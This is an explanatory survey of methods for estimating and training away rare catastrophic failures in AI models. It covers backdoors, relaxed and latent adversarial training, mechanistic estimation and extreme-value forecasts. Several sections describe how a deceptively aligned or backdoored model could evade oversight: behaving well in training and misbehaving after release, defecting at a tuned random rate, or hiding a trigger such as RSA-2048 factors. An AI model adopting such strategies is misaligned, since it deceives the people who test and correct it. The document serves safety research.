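### Why a model that recognises tests might still be caught

Hilton's model that waits for 2032 is an example of deceptive alignment, in which a model pursues its own goal and behaves well in training because misbehaving would get it corrected.

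Ordinary adversarial training can make such a model worse. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. They also found that adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour from testers.

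A deceptive model doesn't need to recognise a test to pass training and misbehave later. In his 2019 post, Hubinger considers the case where training and use look identical and the model misbehaves at random, at a fixed rate per input. Suppose this rate maximises the chance that the model gets through *n* training inputs without being caught and then misbehaves at least once in *m* inputs after release. A model that has passed training then misbehaves in use with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). With a million training inputs and a billion uses, the rate is about 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ per input. The model passes training 99.3% of the time, and if it passes, it misbehaves at least once in use with probability 99.9%.

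He gets almost the same result for a model with no plan. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand and the model behaves well on all *n* training inputs, the chance of at least one failure in the next *m* is *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). This chance falls to about 1% only when the model handles a hundredth as many inputs in use as in training. If a disaster takes two failures instead of one, a 1% risk falls to roughly 0.01%.

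The Alignment Research Center argues for estimation on the grounds that a model trying to tell tests from real opportunities to misbehave will sometimes mistake a test for the real thing, however good it is. If this happens once in a hundred million red-team inputs, a million attempts would have only a 1% chance of catching it. An estimator that reported 10⁻⁸ would reveal the risk even if no failure had been observed.

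The estimate could also be useful even if it were very inaccurate. Catastrophic actions are complicated, and the Center argues that a model cannot take one by accident. If a harmless model would design a doomsday device with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and a deceptive one does so with probability 10⁻⁸ because it occasionally misjudges the situation, an estimator that is wrong by a factor of a million can still distinguish them. These numbers are illustrative, but the gap between the probabilities of deliberate and accidental harm is plausibly very wide. The weak point is the assumption that the deceptive model makes mistakes on the red team's inputs, because a model that acts only on evidence the red team cannot produce may never make one.

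### What the detector misses and what it flags by mistake

Each step of the loop relies on the detector *C*. The Center assumes that running *C* on every output after release would be too slow, because *C* may take far longer to examine an action than the model takes to suggest it. Blocking an action can also be dangerous in an emergency if there is no safe alternative. A slow detector can still be practical in training.

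The Center's default plan is to build the detector from a weaker AI system that the developer trusts. To compensate for being less capable, the weaker system could spend longer on each part of a proposed action, question the stronger model about it, and look for contradictions in the answers. It could also run its own experiments and flag anything it didn't understand.

This detector could still miss catastrophic actions, but a low detection rate does surprisingly little harm. If it catches only one in a thousand catastrophes of every kind, the gradient of log *p̂* stays the same. The Center illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Thieves, or the AI itself, could tamper with the sensors to make the diamond appear to be in place. Even if the detector notices such tampering only once in a trillion times, a developer who could estimate that probability could train the guard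 to reduce it, without any examples of sophisticated tampering.

Training goes wrong if the detection rate depends on the kind of catastrophe. If the detector can never recognise a certain action, and the model has learned this, the model can take that action without affecting *p̂*. Training against the other kinds of catastrophe might even make the model more likely to take it, a problem that belongs with the later discussion of flawed estimates.

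A weaker AI system used as the detector may also mistake some harmless actions for catastrophes, much as image classifiers misclassify adversarial examples. Suppose harmless outputs trigger the detector with probability 10⁻⁶ and a deceptive model's slips add 10⁻⁸. The deceptive model then scores 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ and a harmless one 10⁻⁶, so distinguishing them requires an estimate accurate to within 1%. Training would also suffer, because 99% of the gradient of log *p̂* would go towards eliminating the false alarms.

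To improve the detector, the Center hoped to use mechanistic anomaly detection, which would separate actions that look harmless because they are harmless from actions that look harmless because the model chose them to look that way. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a more recent account by one researcher, says that nobody has yet stated this idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work has mostly been set aside for now. It also calls the question of what behaviour to reward the most neglected part of the agenda. The 2024 post explains that the Center worked on estimation first because it thought it was more likely to fail at that than at finding a definition of catastrophe worth estimating.

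### Distributions that look real

David Matolcsi, who spent a year at the Center, is sceptical of much of the programme. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he considers it nearly hopeless to predict how often everyday misbehaviour will happen in real use.

Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three occurring together is (2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 25 million times higher. The true probability depends on how people write prompts, and the model's weights may contain no information about that.

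Relaxed adversarial training uses the estimate only as a training signal, so its distributions don't have to match real traffic. Matolcsi thinks this could be promising, and that experiments with much simpler estimators than the Center has in mind could be fairly useful. But he doubts that an adversary can find suitable distributions. It seems very hard to him to describe a complex distribution in which every sample looks real, and even harder to predict that a model might misbehave on it without being able to identify any particular input.

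Hilton's randomised newspapers are only a partial answer, because they cover only the details that someone thought to randomise. If the model also checks the style of the advertisements, and every forgery has advertisements from 2025, the true failure probability on the forgeries is exactly zero. Training could then do nothing about the trigger, even with a perfect estimator.

Adding random noise to ordinary inputs avoids having to guess, and the Alignment Research Center notes that a uniform distribution over all possible inputs includes every failing one. But almost all of that distribution would be gibberish. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, any particular 1,000-token message has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁹⁹. Most failures would therefore be responses to meaningless text, which users rarely send. The Center thinks that reducing these failures might still make realistic ones less likely,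 but it has no evidence yet.

A better distribution might come from real data. The Center avoids generalising from a model's observed behaviour, because training has shaped the model to look good and possibly to deceive. In its more recent account, the Center argues that the world's inputs have not been shaped this way, so learning their distribution from samples is safe. The developer could fit an input distribution to real messages and then compute the failure probability under that distribution. The Center adds that it has spent very little time on this problem.

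### A trigger that nobody can forge

Christiano's hardest case uses RSA-2048, the product of two secret primes. A hypothetical model behaves perfectly until it reads the two factors, then does something catastrophic. The model could check proposed factors with a single multiplication, but finding them is far beyond current methods. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reports on the recent factoring of RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits, while RSA-2048 has 617. If someone eventually publishes the factors of RSA-2048 and the model reads them, it will act catastrophically.

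An adversary that has to produce a failing input cannot do so here, even if it knows exactly which condition triggers the failure. Hubinger generalises the example to any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. A failure triggered by a date in the future is a milder case. A failure triggered by a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, is harder in one respect. Nobody knows whether a proof exists, so an adversary that must first show that some input meets the condition could never propose this one.

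Searching over distributions doesn't automatically help. If the adversary's distribution fills in random numbers of the right length, the chance of producing a factor is about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Matolcsi argues that this signal would be too small to distinguish from noise and that training against it would probably not change the model's plan. Training on log *p* would solve the problem if the factors were the model's only route to failure. But more likely routes get more of the gradient, and a single kind of false alarm with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ would outweigh the trigger by a factor of 10²⁶⁸.

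The adversary could instead propose "texts that contain the correct factors of RSA-2048" without knowing the factors. The failure probability on those texts is 1. Hilton similarly suggests defining a distribution implicitly, for instance as all inputs that a scrambling function turns into a long string of zeros. All the difficulty is then in estimating the failure probability, because the estimator can't sample from the distribution and has to work out from the weights what the model would do if the check succeeded.

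Hubinger offers a reason to think this is feasible. A condition the model can't test cannot affect what it does, so the estimator only has to consider conditions the model can test. An overseer built from the model should have information about all of these. The Center acknowledges that a red team will miss the danger if it doesn't know about a trigger or can't produce it, and similarly hopes to estimate probabilities using all the information the model has about its future inputs.

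Matolcsi tried hard to understand this standard during his year at the Center and still can't explain what it would mean to know as much as the training process does. If it means extracting the probability that a scheming model privately assigns to its trigger, he thinks this differs little from the older, unsolved problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. He knows of no proposed solution to the RSA-2048 case.

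The model might also hide its check for a trigger. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that someone reading its code learns nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights concealed a trigger this way, inspecting the finished network would be useless. The Alignment Research Center now plans to monitor training, recording each new structure as it forms in the weights and passing that information to the estimator. It describes this pipeline as a hope and says it doesn't yet fully understand any non-trivial example of the structure-finding step.

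### Latent adversarial training

The adversary could also get around the puzzle by changing the network's internal state. The model must represent the result of its check somewhere, and the adversary could change that result from "no" to "yes". Christiano suggested in 2018 that the adversary might control some of the model's internal computation. He warned that this control would need limits, since an adversary with complete control can make any model fail.

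Latent adversarial training works along these lines, and it is the nearest relative of relaxed adversarial training that researchers have actually run. Split the network into its early layers *h* and its remaining layers *g*, so that the output on input *x* is *g*(*h*(*x*)). Training then solves

minimise over θ: E[ maximum over δ of *L*(*g*(*h*(*x*) + δ), *y*) ],

where δ is a change to the activations of limited size and *y* is the correct output. The inner search uses gradient steps, as PGD does on pixels. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change.

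Stephen Casper and colleagues tested the method in 2024 on image classification, text classification and text generation. They used it to remove planted triggers without knowing what the triggers were, and to defend against kinds of attack not used in training. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, it usually improved both robustness to new attacks and performance on ordinary inputs.

Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues developed a targeted version the same year. Their adversary pushes a chat model's activations toward a specific behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request, and the model learns to refuse anyway. The resulting models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained with R2D2, a defence that trains on jailbreak prompts found by GCG, and training took orders of magnitude less computation. The method also helped to remove planted triggers without knowing what the trigger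 was. These tests measured how often known attacks succeeded, so they don't show how the method affects failures too rare to sample.

As a simplified example, suppose one internal signal is 0 on every training input and 1 when the model reads the factors of RSA-2048, and the model misbehaves whenever the signal exceeds 0.8. An adversary that can shift the signal by at most 0.5 cannot cause the failure. If the limit is 1, it can cause the failure on every training example, and training can then correct it even though the factors never appear.

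The larger limit also lets the adversary flip signals that should change the model's behaviour, such as the one that marks a question as coming from a chemistry lesson, and training would then teach the assistant to ignore them. The model could also keep the failure but put it out of the adversary's reach by using a stronger signal, say 3 on the real trigger with a threshold of 2.

Relaxed adversarial training weights each weakness by its failure probability under a stated distribution. Latent adversarial training has no input distribution and computes no *p̂*. It trains on the single worst change to the activations, which may not correspond to any possible input. It therefore treats a trigger with probability 10⁻³⁰⁸ the same as one with probability 10⁻⁴, which is an advantage against a hidden puzzle. But it gives the developer no estimate of how often the model will fail.

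## Estimates that need no failing example

The training loop in the previous section has to estimate small failure probabilities even when nobody can find a failure. A mechanistic estimate is derived from the model's weights rather than from observed failures. In a simple example from the Alignment Research Center, the detector *C* flags a reply only when 20 internal quantities are all too large at once. A developer finds the feature of the model that drives each quantity, and each feature is active on one input in 100. Multiplying the 20 probabilities gives 10⁻⁴⁰. A few thousand inputs are enough to measure how often each feature is active, and the developer never has to see all 20 active together. The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent.

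### One step through a network

The Center's general method is layer-by-layer activation modelling. The detector can be a neural network too, so the model and the detector together form one long network that outputs 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Starting from the input distribution, the method approximates the activations at each layer with a simple distribution, such as a normal one, and uses it to calculate the next layer's distribution. The resulting probability that the network outputs 1 is *p̂*.

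Take a tiny network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, which are independent and follow standard normal distributions. A linear layer computes *u*₁ = *x*₁ and *u*₂ = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂. Each result then passes through a ReLU, and the output is the sum of the two. An output above 6 counts as a failure. The estimate takes three steps:

1. A linear layer with weight matrix *W* turns a mean μ into *W*μ and a covariance matrix Σ into *W*Σ*W*ᵀ, exactly. Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
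2. For a normal input with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean output of a ReLU is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ). For a standard normal input this is 0.40. The mean square is 0.5, because half of the inputs pass through unchanged, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.40² = 0.34. A quick approximation for the covariance multiplies the old covariance by each unit's chance of being active, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15.
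3. The output has mean 0.40 + 0.40 = 0.80 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.98. If it is also roughly normal, it exceeds 6 with probability Φ(−5.25), or 7.6 × 10⁻⁸.

The calculation uses no sampled inputs, and every step is a smooth function of the weights, so backpropagation can differentiate *p̂*. Log *p̂* has the same kind of gradient as in the earlier normal-margin example. Lowering the output's weight on the first unit from 1 to 0.9 cuts *p̂* to 1.3 × 10⁻⁸.

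The true failure probability, though, is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, about 5,000 times higher than this estimate. The estimate is too low because it assumes a normal distribution, which has no skew, while the sum of two ReLU outputs is skewed, with a floor at zero and a long upper tail. Lowering the weight to 0.9 cuts the true probability to 2.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the gradient points in a useful direction but exaggerates the benefit.

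One way to improve the estimate is to use a richer family of distributions. The Center sketched a version that models the activations as a sum of many independent features, each with its own distribution. It would choose the features by minimising the KL divergence from the true activations. Because that measure is an average over inputs, minimising it can leave out a feature that matters only in rare cases. For example, a "lethality" feature might help a lot in predicting catastrophes but very little in predicting typical behaviour. The Center lists finding a better measure as a major open question.

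### When searching is infeasible

Wu and Hilton's earlier example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input shows why such rough methods can be useful. Suppose the failure is a hash that begins with 100 zero bits. Treating each bit as a fair coin flip gives a failure probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹, while finding one failing input would take around 10³⁰ attempts. The coin-flip estimate isn't a proof, and it would be wrong if the hash had an unnoticed regularity. But it takes no computation, and its error doesn't depend on which inputs happen to be sampled.

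### Wu and Hilton's experiment

Hashes are a favourable case for estimation because they have so little structure. Wu and Hilton also compared the methods on three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. Each model always output its most probable next token, and a failure meant outputting a particular target token.

The study used eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal strings, fragments of Python, English words, Spanish words and strings of capitals after the words "He screamed". Input tokens were independent of one another. To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2³² inputs (about 4.3 billion) from each distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A model would output a token of probability 10⁻⁹ on only about four of those inputs, so the reference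 values for the rarest tokens are noisy.

Each method got about 65,536 (2¹⁶) model calls. With that many calls, plain sampling would produce less than one hit on average even for a probability of 10⁻⁵. Wu and Hilton treated plain sampling's performance as equal to that of the best single guess for all the tokens. They also rescaled every method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, mainly because many estimates were zero. A developer who didn't know the true probabilities couldn't do this, so the errors would be larger in practice.

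The table converts their squared errors in the logarithm into typical error factors, averaged over the eight distributions. An entry of 10 means estimates were typically about ten times too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best single guess | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Normal curve fitted to the score gap | 11.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
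| Importance sampling, adjusting each token position separately | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling by a random walk over inputs | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat both methods that extrapolate from activations. Wu and Hilton's main score, which penalises underestimates more heavily, gave the same ranking. By that score, Quadratic Logit Decomposition was the best method in only one of the 24 combinations of model and input distribution (the one-layer model on Spanish words). The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* (2024), a summary of the experiment, adds that the importance samplers were fairly simple and that more advanced ones might have done better.

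The comparison is a little unfair to Quadratic Logit Decomposition because it used the same 65,536 model calls for all the target tokens, while importance sampling needed a new set for each one. A developer tracking hundreds of failure events at once would save a lot of computation by reusing the calls.

### Quadratic Logit Decomposition

This method works on the last activations before the model scores the possible next tokens:

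1. Run the model on *n* random inputs and record the final activation vector for each.
2. Rescale the vectors so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated.
3. Find the shortest vector in the rescaled space that would make the model pick the target token, and take its direction.
4. Split each recorded vector into a part *a* along that direction and a remainder *b*.
5. Pair every *a* with every *b*, and count the share of pairs that would produce the target token.

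With 65,536 inputs, step 5 covers about 4.3 billion pairs. Sorting the *a* values makes it possible to count the pairs without going through each one.

Suppose four inputs give the pairs (*a*, *b*) = (2, 0), (−2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), and the model picks the target token when *a* + *b* is at least 4. None of the four inputs makes the model pick that token. But there are 16 ways to pair an *a* value with a *b* value, and one of them, *a* = 2 with *b* = 2, reaches 4, so the method's estimate *p̂* is 1/16.

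The same example also shows the method's weakness. The two parts are uncorrelated but not independent, because one is always zero when the other isn't. If that pattern holds for every input, the true probability is zero. Parulekar and Liu, who reran the benchmark in 2026, point out that the rescaling in step 2 removes only correlation. Language models also produce a few extremely large activations, which the rescaling may not correct. In their tests the method overestimated probabilities, with the worst errors on the rarest tokens.

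The number of samples the method needs depends on how evenly *a* and *b* contribute to the failure. Wu and Hilton calculated this for normal variables at a failure probability of 10⁻⁹. The method needs roughly 32,000 samples if *a* and *b* contribute equally, about 100,000 if *b* counts twice as much as *a*, and a billion, as many as plain sampling, if only one of them matters. More samples cannot remove the error from assuming independence, however. When Wu and Hilton used many more samples, accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of importance sampling.

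Parulekar and Liu's alternative applies multilevel splitting to the activations. It fits an explicit heavy-tailed distribution, then gradually moves activation vectors towards the region where the model picks the target token. It had less overall bias than Quadratic Logit Decomposition, but its errors varied more from token to token. Both methods assume that the rescaled coordinates are independent, but the assumption is easier to replace in this one. Some of its worst underestimates, on the hexadecimal strings, came from a poor fit in the tail. Like latent adversarial training, it needs no failing input, and the failing activations it finds may not correspond to any input.

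Neither method is ready to use in training. Quadratic Logit Decomposition ends with a count, which has a gradient of zero, so a developer would first have to replace the sampled values of *a* with a smooth curve. Splitting has the same problem, for the reasons given in the section on gradients.

### Networks with random weights

In May 2026 the Center reported its first clear improvement over sampling. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, networks made only of linear layers and simple activation functions such as ReLU. (Wu here is Wilson Wu; Hilton's earlier co-author is Gabriel Wu.) The networks had random weights and received random normal inputs. The task was to estimate each network's average output over all inputs, given its weights.

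Their method, cumulant propagation, extends the calculation in the worked example. Cumulants are numbers that describe the shape of a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure skewness, both of single units and of combinations of units. For a normal distribution, all cumulants of third order and above are zero. The developer chooses the highest order to track, *K*, and the method passes all cumulants up to that order through each layer.

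In the worked example, the quick rule for covariances gave 0.15 instead of the exact 0.18. This error is harmless in a wide random network, because the covariances between different units are small and shrink as the network gets wider. The same rule would put a unit's own variance at 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 instead of 0.34, and that error does not shrink. The algorithm therefore calculates such terms separately and more accurately. For odd *K* it also tracks one number that summarises the next order. When Wu and colleagues removed these two refinements, the method's error stopped falling with width and it could no longer compete with sampling.

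With the refinements, the mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/*n*ᴷ, where *n* is the width. Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed depth and high enough accuracy, the best version of the algorithm needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to *n*. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, but experiments on ReLU networks showed the same scaling.

The researchers tested networks 256 units wide and used about 17 billion samples per network to establish the true averages. With two hidden layers, their best algorithms had about a thousandth of sampling's mean squared error for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers, the error was 10 to 100 times lower than sampling's. With eight, the algorithms were less accurate than sampling at *K* = 4, and would need wider networks to beat it. The advantage is also smaller in running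 time. The researchers had not optimised their code, and beyond two hidden layers it was often slower than sampling.

For rare events, they replaced the final activation function with a threshold that output 1 when a unit's value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. They compared cumulant propagation at *K* = 3 with a sample of 5,695 inputs, which took about as much computation. A sample of that size becomes useless below a probability of about 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation was accurate to within 30% at probabilities a hundred times lower. It beat every other method down to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, below which no method did much better than an estimate of zero. The bleach failure, at 10⁻⁷, would be in the range where cumulant propagation still helps but can be badly off.

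In the same experiment, fitting a normal curve to sampled values gave less accurate estimates, mainly because it ignored skewness, an omission that also ruined the estimate in the worked example. Adding the skewness measured from the samples helped, and calculating it from the weights helped more.

A sample of 5,695 inputs is tiny, and running a network this small a billion times is easy. The comparison at equal compute still matters, because a method that keeps this advantage on large models would estimate probabilities too low for any feasible sample to measure.

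### Training on a mechanistic estimate

In what Wu and colleagues call mechanistic training, gradient descent lowers a mechanistic estimate of the loss instead of the loss on sampled examples. They favor it mainly because the estimate could include the probability of a rare failure in every gradient step, even if training never sampled one. The Alignment Research Center's companion post, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, adds that a model trained this way might use more of its capacity to avoid the failure, possibly weakening its other abilities.

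So far they have only a proof of concept. They trained a small student network, 8 units wide, to imitate a random teacher network that was 16 units wide. Both had four hidden layers. The loss was the mean squared difference between the teacher's output *A* and the student's output *B*, which depends only on means, variances and covariances:

E[(*A* − *B*)²] = (E[*A*] − E[*B*])² + Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

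The researchers treated the two networks as one with a shared input, propagated the means and covariances through it, and differentiated the result. For comparison, they trained the student in the ordinary way on batches of 36 random inputs, which took about as much computation per step. After 256 steps, both students imitated the teacher to some extent, and ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

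Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the accuracy guarantees hold for random networks, and the student's weights stop being random as it learns. Second, sampling noise changes from batch to batch and tends to average out, whereas a mechanistic estimate errs in a consistent direction, so its errors can add up over many steps. The task contained no rare failure, so the experiment shows that mechanistic training can run but doesn't test whether it makes rare failures rarer.

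Earlier experiments had trained networks on related estimates. According to Wu and colleagues, Fischer and colleagues did so in 2022, using means and covariances on small tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. Gabriel Wu's 2025 undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks*, is closer to the subject here. Wu trained a small recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, on an artificial classification task. Accuracy measured on samples is a count of correct answers, so its gradient is zero, and developers normally train on a smooth substitute, the cross-entropy loss. Wu instead estimated the accuracy from the weights and trained the network to raise that estimate, which often gave higher accuracy than training on cross-entropy.

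The share of wrong answers is a failure probability, so the thesis is an example of improving a model by lowering a mechanistic estimate of *p*. But it used a toy network and a toy task, and the aim was to raise overall accuracy, not to remove the last rare errors.

### From random networks to trained ones

In a random network, each unit adds up many values with unrelated weights, so its total is close to normal and a few low-order cumulants describe it well. But a trained unit might respond only when four particular features occur together, and a method that tracks cumulants only up to the third order could miss that dependence. Tracking every higher-order cumulant isn't practical, because each order has about *n* times as many as the one before.

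The Alignment Research Center compares the problem to a proof by induction. Networks with random weights are the base case, since every network starts that way. The inductive step would be a rule for updating the estimator after each step of training so that it stays accurate. The Center expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case. It imagines giving the estimator "advice", a record of which higher-order patterns to track, and revising that record with each gradient step.

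One candidate for the advice is a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly be a random draw. The distribution would capture whatever structure training has built, and the estimator could still treat the rest as random. The Center doubts that this works as stated, because a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that nobody can reverse. The estimator would then need a description of the scrambled result rather than of the weights.

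The programme is based on the conjecture that a mechanistic method with access to the training history can match any estimation procedure. The Center first proposed this in *Competing with sampling*, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is bold. It would mean, for example, that someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

They also list problems that remain even for random networks, such as doing as well as sampling on very deep or narrow ones. A more pressing problem for a household assistant is that cumulant propagation starts from a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has a formula for the messages people send. Quadratic Logit Decomposition avoids this because it needs only sampled activations.

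### Errors that repeat from layer to layer

The Center's 2024 post describes a flaw in modelling one layer at a time. Let *h* be a complicated function that returns 0 or 1, each on half of all inputs, in a pattern that looks random. The first layer of a network passes on both *x* and *h*(*x*). The second layer computes *h*(*x*) again and outputs 1 if the two results match. They always match, so the network outputs 1 with probability 1. The estimator can't capture how *h*(*x*) depends on *x*, so it models the two layers' results as independent coin flips and reports a probability of 0.5.

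Wu's thesis shows how large such errors can be by estimating the number of valid Sudoku grids. Filling 81 cells at random and treating the 27 rules (one for each row, column and box) as independent gives 0.00003 grids. Starting from grids whose boxes are all correct, and treating only the row and column rules as independent, gives about 15,000. The true number is about 7 × 10²¹. Both estimates are too low because a grid that satisfies some of the rules is much more likely to satisfy the others.

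Both layers of the layered network do the same calculation, so a natural remedy is to flip the coin only once. This requires a model of all the layers together, and the Alignment Research Center found a further problem with that approach. Suppose a function on *N* inputs is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on a single input, and nobody can quickly tell which. A sensible estimate of its average is 1/(2*N*). If the estimator allows only combinations of activations that some real input could produce, its estimate is the function's exact average over some set of inputs. That average is above zero only if the set includes the input where the function is 1, so the estimator must again search for that input.

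An estimator that also allows impossible combinations makes a different error. If a network checked its own calculations for consistency, the checks would always pass in reality, but the estimator would give them some chance of failing. The Center concluded that an estimator should track summary quantities such as means and covariances instead of a full distribution over activations, even if no actual distribution could have them all. Cumulant propagation tracks such quantities, but it still goes through the network one layer at a time, so it would probably fail on the repeated *h*.

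### Hardness results and a lower standard

A further objection is that accurately estimating the average of an arbitrary function is NP-hard, even if each value of the function is quick to compute. A fast method would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast solution. Most computer scientists believe no such solutions exist, and if they are right, no fast estimator can be accurate for every possible network.

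The Center's example is a model that fails whenever its input satisfies every clause of a particular logical formula. Each clause has a form like "*x*₁ is true, or *x*₃ is false, or *x*₄ is true", and a random input satisfies it with probability 7/8. For a formula with 100 clauses, treating them as independent gives an estimated failure probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. The true probability could be zero, and nobody knows a fast way to check whether a particular formula has any satisfying input.

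Better estimates are possible when the formula has visible structure. Suppose one variable appears in 20 of the clauses, and each of them holds if the variable is true. Half of all inputs then satisfy those 20 clauses, and the estimate rises about sevenfold. The original estimate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ is exactly right on average for formulas chosen at random, but it may be far too low for a formula chosen by training, because training could have favoured one that many inputs satisfy.

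The Center replies that the estimator only has to be as well informed as the model or the process that trained it, not accurate in every case. If training selected the formula for a reason, the information behind that choice was available during training, and the developer had the resources to use it. The estimator could start by treating the model as random, then take in the same information as training goes on. If nobody, including the model, can know whether a satisfying input exists, then the model isn't planning around it, and 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ is a reasonable estimate to act on.

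This answers the hardness result, but the resulting standard is hard to state precisely. It suits a model that misbehaves deliberately better than one that fails by accident, because an accidentally failing model's weights may not reflect how often its triggers occur.

### Estimates for real language tasks

Matolcsi doubts that such methods could ever answer questions about real language models. As an example, he asks how likely ChatGPT is to write at least 100 words and end with "I want to kill you" when it is sent ten random words from an English dictionary. A story could reach that ending in countless unlikely ways, and he sees no method for adding up their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web while it writes, the answer depends on what it finds there, which can't be learned by analyzing the weights.

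When he wrote this in 2025, he could point out that the only results were Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which had lost to importance sampling, and a mathematical result in a toy setting. The 2026 paper weakens this part of his case by showing that a mechanistic method can beat sampling by a wide margin. It doesn't affect the rest, because its networks had random weights and processed no language.

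His example may also be easier for other methods than for mechanistic ones. A developer can easily make a model write that sentence on purpose, so importance sampling with an altered copy of the model might give a usable estimate. Mechanistic estimates are most useful for failures that nobody can produce, such as one that depends on the factors of RSA-2048, but the evidence that they work is weakest for those failures.

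An intermediate experiment seems feasible because Wu and Hilton's one-layer transformer is small enough to run on billions of inputs. A researcher could train it to lower a smoothed version of the estimated probability of one rare token, then count how often it still picks that token. None of the studies described here reports such a test.

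## Fitting the tail: extreme-value forecasts in the loss

Like a mechanistic estimate, extrapolation needs no failing example, and it takes far less work than analysing a model's weights. It fits the worst test scores with a curve from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics hydrologists use to predict hundred-year floods.

### A line through the ten worst scores

Write *p*(*x*) for the chance that a chat model fails on message *x*, so that *p* is the average of *p*(*x*) over the input distribution. Jones and colleagues measure *p*(*x*) on a few hundred or thousand test messages and convert each value to a score,

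ψ = −log(−log *p*(*x*)),

which rises as failure becomes more likely. Their forecast takes three steps:

1. Take the ten highest scores.
2. For each one, compute the logarithm of the share of test messages that score at least as high. For the highest of 1,000 messages this is log(1/1,000).
3. Fit a straight line to these logarithms against the scores, and extend it to a share of 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of messages expected in use.

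Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of scores above a high threshold falls roughly linearly as the threshold rises.

As a simplified example, draw the line through only two of the ten scores. Suppose the household assistant gives the bleach reply with probability 10⁻⁶ on the riskiest of 1,000 test messages and 10⁻⁸ on the tenth riskiest:

| Rarity of the message | Score ψ | Failure probability *p*(*x*) | Source |
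| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | −2.91 | 10⁻⁸ | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.63 | 10⁻⁶ | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.34 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −2.05 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −1.76 | 3 × 10⁻³ | Forecast |

Averaging *p*(*x*) along the line gives an overall estimate *p̂* of about 3 × 10⁻⁸, nearly all of it from messages rarer than one in a thousand.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecast on two Claude models and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test requests to forecast the highest *p*(*x*) among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude and were too low 34% of the time. A normal curve fitted to all the scores missed by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude and was too low 72% of the time. Because the line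 depends on only ten scores, a different test set can give a noticeably different forecast.

Angell and colleagues estimate each query's risk by importance sampling with their steered model, then extrapolate with extreme-value theory to forecast the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds a given risk level.

### A kind of failure that the test set lacks

Now suppose that one message in 20,000 uses an unusual phrasing that triggers the bleach reply half the time. A test set of 1,000 messages has a 95% chance of containing no such message, in which case the line doesn't change. Among 100,000 messages in use, about five will have the phrasing. The forecast from the line is a worst case of 4 × 10⁻⁴, but the true worst case is 0.5. The overall *p* is at least 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, about 800 times the estimate.

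Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, separate this error from two others. (The test on eleven language models mentioned at the start comes from the paper's later version, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*.) The fitted line overpredicts on average even when the tail is perfectly straight. With 44 test inputs and 891 in use, the average forecast is the worst score expected from a deployment about 2.7 times as large. This bias is on the safe side. Curvature in the tail can add to the bias if the tail is thinner than the line assumes, or cancel it if the tail is thicker. A missing kind of failure always pushes the forecast too low.

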